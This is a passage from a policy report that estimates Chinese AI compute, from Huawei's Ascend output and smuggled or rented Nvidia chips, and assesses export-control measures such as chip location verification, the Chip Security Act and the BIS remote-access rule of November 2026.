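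Both methods make defects more costly. Huawei cut the size of its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950, probably because too many of the large dies SMIC made were defective. If Huawei meets its plan despite these defects, the 970 will approach the peak speed of a chip that Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

### Larger clusters and stacked chips

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, and any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system. Data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared and possibly congested connections. Good software can keep most of the traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei has not published measurements showing how well this works.

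Better connections between chips reduce the time chips spend waiting, so they could narrow the gap in useful work. But they don't increase the number of chips, and they use a lot of power. Huawei's earlier 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable one, according to Tom's Hardware.

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and some signals travel a shorter distance. The company has started with phone chips, where its first partly stacked design raised density by 54 percent. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and give off far more heat.

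Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip. If 70 percent of these chips work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. If manufacturers bonded dies in pairs without testing them first, about half of the phone-chip stacks would work, compared with less than 2 percent of the large-die stacks.

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, but Nvidia may ship stacked processors made on a much denser process in 2028. China can still import most of the bonding tools, including machines from the Austrian company EV Group that join two whole wafers. Supplier states could obstruct this route by restricting those exports, although China is developing its own bonding tools.

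Huawei is applying a similar method to memory. It plans to present an HBM design in 2027 that bonds whole wafers and has a data connection twice as wide as the current standard, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). So far the details come only from a conference programme. Bonding whole wafers also requires very precise alignment.

### Huawei's claims and a more hopeful view

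Some of Huawei's own figures support Epoch AI's estimates. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen claimed that the company's 8,192-chip SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of a forthcoming Nvidia system. That system contains 72 chips, which Huawei counted as 144 because each has two processor dies. The claim implies that one Nvidia chip is about 17 times as fast as one Huawei chip, close to Epoch AI's figure of 17.5 for 2027. Xu also acknowledged that China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time.

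Huawei's largest announced systems are harder to reconcile with its supply of memory. In 2025 it presented one "SuperCluster" with more than 500,000 chips and another with more than a million, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). Converge Digest reports that the first would equal about 265,000 H100e and is due in late 2026. It would need more 950DTs than the 320,000 Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year. The second, due a year later, would equal about a million H100e, roughly what Huawei could make in all of 2028 with Chinese HBM. The announced sizes are the largest the design allows, and Huawei may never build a system that big.

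Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan is less pessimistic, arguing that "the effective gap is narrowing" through better packaging, networks and software, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chan is referring to the capability of whole systems, so he could be right even if Huawei's share of raw compute stays very low. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has also moved the first Ascend 960 forward from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. An earlier launch does little for total output if memory remains scarce. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing tight supplies of components.

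Even very fast growth in Chinese memory production would leave Huawei behind Nvidia in 2030. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above one outside estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

### A small share can be a large quantity

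Comparing Huawei's output with the chips one frontier laboratory uses is a more useful test of whether such a laboratory could operate on Chinese chips than comparing it with Nvidia's output, which suits the broader question of whether China can match American computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates OpenAI's chip fleet from the electrical power OpenAI has disclosed.

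| Quantity | H100e |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2023 | 103,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 output, Chinese HBM only | About 120,000 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2024 | 386,000 |
| Huawei's 2026 output, all memory | 880,000 |
| Huawei's 2028 output, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.7 million |

One year of Huawei's production equals about half the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving its customers. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, these could increase OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter, which would lower Huawei's share to about 40 percent. Chips also accumulate over several years, so two years of production at the 2026 rate would give China about as many H100e as OpenAI had.

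The comparison also overstates Huawei's capacity in other ways. About 380,000 of its 880,000 H100e come from 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. The remaining 500,000 or so still exceed OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. If Ascend chips did only half as much useful work as they are rated for, the year's output would amount to 440,000 H100e.

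Huawei also sells to many customers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have placed orders, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs (about 80,000 H100e) at one site in Inner Mongolia to run its models. A government that treated frontier AI as a national priority could direct far more to a single project. Barnett put frontier training at 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so even 1 percent of Nvidia's output could be enough if one developer had most of it.

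Huawei's share is small partly because Nvidia's output is growing fast. If the United States and its allies restricted frontier AI at home, their labs might stop using much of that output for new models, and China would then need fewer chips to catch up.

Countries other than China cannot count on Huawei's chips. Huawei does not plan to export AI chips on a large scale because demand in China already exceeds what it can make, though it may send limited quantities to countries with an urgent need, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. A laboratory that left the United States for a country without a chip industry would therefore still depend mainly on Nvidia's chips, unless China decided to share some of its scarce supply.

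## Smuggled Nvidia chips

American rules stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips legally, but smugglers sell them in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, about a third of China's, and nearly 40 percent of what OpenAI had at the time. Even the low end would be enough for several frontier training clusters, which casts doubt on the premise that suppliers can detect and refuse the buyers they want to exclude.

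### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI made one estimate from evidence of chips leaving the legal supply chain and another from evidence of sellers inside China. In principle the two should agree, because a smuggler has to obtain a chip before selling it.

The diversion estimate starts with cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 282,000 H100e, and allegations involving just two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90 percent of that. Epoch AI reduced the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then allowed for smuggling that nobody has discovered:

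smuggled compute = alleged compute that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, although a note in its report gives the top of the range as 60 percent. Epoch AI based these figures partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier sales.

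Much of the range comes from the assumed share of smuggling that investigators detected. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the median diversion estimate of 530,000 H100e implies that about 130,000 of the alleged H100e reached China. The total would be about 160,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling, and 1.3 million if they had found 10 percent.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Sales per seller are harder to establish, and Epoch AI's usual range is from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers averaged 1,900 chips each, for example, they would sell about 140,000 a year. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips and scales up the total to include the rest. This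 gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Much of the evidence comes from the sellers themselves, who have reason to exaggerate their stock.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The estimates' agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips may be counted in both.

Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted each of those chips as one H100e and added its own estimate for 2025. The table gives the median estimates in H100e.

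| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, using CNAS for 2024 | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The two-year medians come from simulations, so they need not equal the sum of the annual medians. Most of the disagreement is over which chips smugglers sold in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, a chip about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of older chips. The estimates are related because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

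ChinaTalk's figures make smuggling look less important to China. An estimated 452,000 smuggled H100e would be about 16 percent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China has access to. But that total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI leaves out. ChinaTalk also estimates that China legally bought about 460,000 H100e from foreign companies, so smugglers may have supplied about as many as legal foreign sellers did.

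Buyers' records account for only a tiny part of these totals. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, which examined contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Those purchases support the claim that ordinary Chinese institutions can get restricted chips, but they are little evidence of how many chips private companies have, because these companies do not normally publish their contracts.

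### The Supermicro case

The largest alleged diversion involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, its former Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology. According to the indictment, they sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China, and used false records and dummy servers to deceive auditors.

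A court has so far established only part of this. Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, October 2026). A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

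The amount that reached China is also uncertain. The indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million arrived there in April and May 2025, and that most of the rest went there too. Epoch AI therefore estimates the total at between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The full $2.5 billion would be about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e.

The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the alleged front company provided one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned from 2024 to 2025. A server maker has little commercial reason to question a customer that large.

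### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of the offshore unit of a Chinese gaming firm in 2023. It became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia and rents computing power to Chinese companies. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, or they could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not checked. Epoch AI therefore models the number that reached China as anywhere from zero to all 50,000.

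American officials have confirmed that they are investigating Megaspeed. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce had begun looking into the company in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Commerce agents and Singapore police then inspected Megaspeed's premises, and the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips then left the country.

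The most serious claims come from journalists and their unnamed sources. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* cites a Financial Times report that many of the processors went on to China, and a Straits Times report that Indonesian police had found rows of empty server racks at a local subsidiary. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's own review had found no evidence of diversion by December 2025, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

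The investigation suggests that detecting a suspicious buyer may not be enough to stop its supplies. The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia responded that the Commerce Department had given it permission.

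The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases fit a general pattern. A company that may legally buy chips orders them openly, and somebody diverts them after delivery. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so excluding a buyer depends on their checks as well as Nvidia's. Grunewald and Fist argue that American law encourages these companies to check as little as possible, because an exporter faces criminal penalties only for wilful violations.

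### Chips compared with cigarettes and oil

AI chips are worth far more by weight than cigarettes or oil. One smuggler reportedly arranged the sale of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. A server with eight H100s weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so the cargo was worth about $3,000 a kilogram. Cigarettes at $5 a pack are worth about $250 a kilogram, and oil at $93 a barrel is worth less than 70 cents a kilogram. A few lorries can therefore carry a valuable load of AI servers, while Russia needs a fleet of tankers to evade sanctions on its oil.

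Chips are easier to identify than oil or cigarettes. Each chip has a serial number, whereas oil from different sources can be mixed and cigarettes are burned when smoked. But a serial number is useful only if an inspector reads it on a real machine or the machine reports it. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors accuse the defendants of putting serial numbers on dummy servers to get past auditors.

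Unlike a smuggled cigarette, a smuggled chip needs a server, a fast network, electricity and cooling after delivery, and the server may need repairs and software updates. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues smuggled servers tend not to last because they receive no official support. Chinese buyers apparently accept the risk. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what manufacturers charge, although Grunewald and Fist found that prices in 2024 were not much higher than in the United States.

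A developer needs thousands of connected chips to train a frontier model, while a cigarette smuggler can make money from a single carton. Needing so many chips gives suppliers more chances to notice the smuggling, but only until the developer has completed its cluster, because the chips keep working for years.

### What 10,000 H100e would cost

A small laboratory that wanted 10,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), the bottom of Barnett's range for frontier training, could use 10,000 H100s or 4,000 B200s. The table uses prices from three sets of transactions in Epoch AI's data.

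| Basis for the price | Chips needed | Price per H100e | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at manufacturers' prices | 10,000 | $25,000 | $250 million |
| H100s from a Chinese smuggler in 2024 | 10,000 | $50,000 | $500 million |
| Chinese resale market in mid-2025, about half B200s | about 5,500 | $23,000 | $230 million |

The laboratory would also need a building with about 13 megawatts of power for H100s, not counting cooling and networking, judging by the Amazon cluster that Sastry and colleagues described. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the cluster could perform 10^24 operations in a little over a day and 10^26 in about sixteen weeks.

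A wealthy backer could afford this, but a start-up without one probably could not. An order of that size would also attract attention. The sale of 2,400 H100s was large enough for Nvidia to require an in-person inspection, and 10,000 is about four times as many. Splitting the order among several buyers would make each purchase less conspicuous, but the laboratory would still have to bring the chips together.

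Smugglers may already have supplied almost as many chips to Russia, which lacks an advanced chip industry. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. If that report is right, a displaced laboratory's main obstacles are money and organisation. But the chips may not have ended up in one cluster, and Russia already had years of practice evading sanctions.

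Ten thousand H100e is also a tiny share of legal production. Nvidia may make 23 million H100e in 2026, and a 3 percent leak would fill nearly 70 clusters of this size. Most of China's smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers, so a leak that large would not necessarily make it easy to set up 70 rogue laboratories. But controls strict enough to keep a large country short of compute may still let through enough for one small laboratory.

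### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let an owner prove that a chip is still in a permitted country. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. Since the signal cannot outrun light, the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

The distance d to a chip is at most vt/2, where t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of light in fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is within 400 kilometres. Mainland China is more than 1,500 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 15 milliseconds.

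A late reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or have a slow connection. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* reports a small test in which the method often raised false alarms. More landmarks should help, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 could achieve good accuracy worldwide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

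The secret key is another weakness. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, which would let another device answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks in its hardware, a method that correctly recognised up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. Nobody has shown that it works on hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

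In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill requiring it, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this account.

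On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server sends data to Nvidia, and the two newest chip generations can also prove their identity cryptographically. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will penalise customers who ignore it.

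### Inspectors, informers and registries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American chip export controls, is small for the job. Grunewald and Fist found that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They estimated that smugglers in three reported cases had probably earned more than twice BIS's annual enforcement spending, and recommended raising the agency's budget from $191 million to $313 million.

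More inspectors would help most in the countries that chips pass through on their way to China, because Chinese law and an agreement with Beijing restrict what BIS can investigate inside China. The evidence on whether inspections work is mixed. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* reports that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, but those investigations show that large operations could run for some time before anyone stopped them.

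Company insiders can report smuggling that inspectors miss. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their tips, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Grunewald and Fist point to a similar programme for securities fraud, which has helped the US government collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Whistleblowers may be harder to recruit in China, where they would risk retaliation from the state.

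A registry would record each controlled chip and its owner. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a chip. BIS could then compare what a company bought with what inspectors find on its premises. A similar comparison in the Megaspeed investigation, between imports and Nvidia's count, produced the gap of 50,000 chips but did not establish where those chips were.

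### Objections to tracking

Buyers may distrust any chip that can reveal its location. In 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking isn't yet workable and could do more harm than good. If customers moved to other suppliers, the United States would lose some of the leverage the controls depend on.

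The security risk depends on the design. A simple location check needs the chip's identity and the time of its reply, and reveals nothing about the model running on it. Software that sends more data to Nvidia gives spies and hackers a more valuable target. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that an earlier version of the tracking bill excluded consumer hardware, barred features that would weaken cybersecurity and did not require a remote off switch. Without the switch, the system is safer for customers but cannot disable the smuggled chips it reports.

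### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

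The Act requires less than its supporters sometimes suggest. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, and the department can choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that a company could prepare for an inspection it expected, and proposes random visits like those used for nuclear sites. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case supports the objection.

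The Act would also do little about chips already in China. It applies when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so most of the estimated 660,000 H100e would fall outside it. Its purpose is to detect chips in countries such as China, which is narrower than stopping frontier AI. A forbidden laboratory could pass every location check if it bought its chips through a front company in Malaysia and kept them there.

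## Data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf

A Chinese developer does not need to smuggle Nvidia chips if it can rent them in Malaysia, which can legally import them, and use them remotely from China. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the money, land and electricity to host campuses for frontier AI, but like Malaysia it makes no AI chips. Whether either country could shelter a restricted laboratory depends on how much control the United States keeps over chips abroad.

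### What a frontier data centre needs

An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment might add a quarter, for a total of around 160 megawatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the site would spend about $110 million a year on electricity. Cheap energy helps a host country attract data centres, but the site's chips would cost $2.5 billion at manufacturers' prices, more than four times as much as five years of power.

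Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. Nvidia's newer racks hold 72 chips and draw about 130 kilowatts, as much as a hundred American homes. Operators pipe liquid to the chips and release the heat outdoors through chillers or cooling towers, which takes more power in hot places such as Johor and Abu Dhabi.

A data centre usually takes one to three years to build, and the power connection is often the slowest part. But in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, using portable gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power.

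Large clusters also need frequent repair. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Roughly half the faults were in the chips or their memory. If each of those had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year. The true rate was probably lower, since technicians can fix some faults with a restart.

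OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of the larger current sites. Its developers planned eight buildings with 370,000 square metres of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the owners had raised $15 billion for the site and that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for it. Construction began in June 2024, and OpenAI was using the first chips about a year later.

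A campus of that size is very hard to hide. Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits to estimate how much compute a site holds. In 2025 environmental campaigners flew over the Memphis site with a thermal camera and counted the turbines that were running. Outsiders have much more trouble finding out who is using the chips.

### Chinese tenants in Johor

American rules have barred Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips since 2022, but it was less clear whether they covered renting the chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes earlier advice from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user.

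Much of the resulting business went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for Chinese companies, including ByteDance, which owns TikTok. By November 2026 the Malaysian government had approved 117 data centres, of which 55 were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Investors had put nearly $100 billion into the industry since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

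According to ChinaTalk, three Johor sites hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of the sites, and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the remaining compute is at an Oracle site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Together, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026, nearly as much as Huawei was expected to make in the whole year. These figures are partly inferred, because ChinaTalk describes the tenants only as likely to be Chinese.

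Estimates of how much China depends on rented chips differ, partly because they measure different things. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published its figures in October 2026. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) gives the institute's percentages for this year and next, and the Russian technology site ServerNews gives the amounts of compute.

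| Estimate | Period | Rented compute (H100e) | Share of the Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, all compute | November 2026 | – | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, compute usable for frontier training | November 2026 | 1.2 million | About a third |
| Institute for Progress, all compute | End of 2026 | 1 million | About a quarter |
| Institute for Progress, all compute | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | About a third |

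The two estimates for 2026 are closer than the fractions suggest. The Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million H100 equivalents, so 1 million rented would be 22 percent. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share rises to a third when it counts only compute suited to training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than domestic ones. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and in April it had estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of all Chinese compute.

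Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed Chinese models and concluded in November that six showed signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies cannot legally import. Singh names the developers as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. DePue published the finding in a post on X, and it does not establish whether the chips were rented or smuggled. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk says the White House has said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwell servers in Thailand.

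The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute China uses abroad.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule against this kind of renting on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers compute provided to subsidiaries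 elsewhere if their ultimate parent is based in one of these countries.

BIS measures compute by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The rule applies above 12 million:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

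Those chips would cost about $19 million and draw about a megawatt. At the training speed assumed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, they would take about two weeks to perform 10^24 operations and about four years to perform 10^26. The threshold is therefore far below what a frontier developer needs. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's computing across connected sites, because BIS counts "linked data centres" that share work as a single system. Supplying 1.2 million H100e in amounts below the threshold would take nearly 1,600 unconnected data centres, which no developer could use as one cluster.

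The rule makes exporters responsible for knowing who rents the chips. An exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew a licence was necessary. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the checks extend to customers from permitted countries who are training models for a Chinese company.

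The rule can also cover chips already in a data centre. If an operator switches them from a permitted customer to a Chinese one, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain licences. Guidance issued on 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

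A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than other countries to divert chips. Almost anyone sending advanced chips there now needs a licence, regardless of who will use them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the reports must name the parties and list the product, quantity, date and final destination. The reports would give BIS part of the chip registry that Grunewald and Fist proposed, though only for American companies in these five countries.

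The main exception to the remote access rule is for recommender systems, which rank videos for a viewer or suggest products to a shopper. A data centre needs no licence if it provides compute only for such a system and the supplier notifies BIS. The software may rank, filter or suggest material but may not generate it. The same chips can run both recommender systems and software that generates material, so BIS has to check what the customer is running as well as who the customer is.

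The rule also changes what chip factories must check. Previously, a chip designer in China could get an advanced chip made abroad if the factory or packaging company accepted certain assurances that the chip was not a restricted data centre chip. BIS has now removed some of those routes, and factories need a licence to ship restricted chips for any designer that BIS has not approved or authorised. This addresses orders like the one that brought Huawei more than 2 million TSMC dies through Sophgo. According to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk, TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers. The change also affects designers in friendly countries, such as Israeli companies, which Holland & Knight point out cannot qualify as "authorised" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

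The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it, and WilmerHale doubts that existing law allows every part of the rule. BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal under an October 2023 regulation covering chips exported "for an entity" based in China. It reads this to include any data centre where a Chinese company rents more than half of the compute. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) observes that the 2023 text did not say this expressly, and that companies had built a regional industry on the opposite reading.

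### How much delay the rule could cause

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how many months it delays China in reaching a given amount of compute. The model counts only chips, including rented ones, in clusters of more than 2,000, because smaller clusters are of little use for frontier training.

The result depends mostly on how much renting the rule actually stops:

share stopped = share covered × share refused a licence × share that does not leak

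ChinaTalk estimates a delay of a little more than a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops. If the rule covered 95 percent of rented compute, BIS refused 80 percent of applications, and a quarter of the refused business continued through front companies, the rule would stop 57 percent of rented compute. The delay would then be a little over six months, close to ChinaTalk's headline estimate of six. If the rule stopped all rented compute, the delay would be about eleven months.

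Each of the three shares is uncertain. ChinaTalk thinks the rule legally covers nearly all visible Chinese rentals, but the recommender exception could greatly reduce that share. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 percent of its revenue from a single customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted that this customer uses most of its chips to recommend videos, much of the Johor rental business would continue as before. BIS will decide applications case by case and has published no criteria, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule at all.

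The rule also leaves a gap because it applies only to foreign data centres. For now, a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to close the gap.

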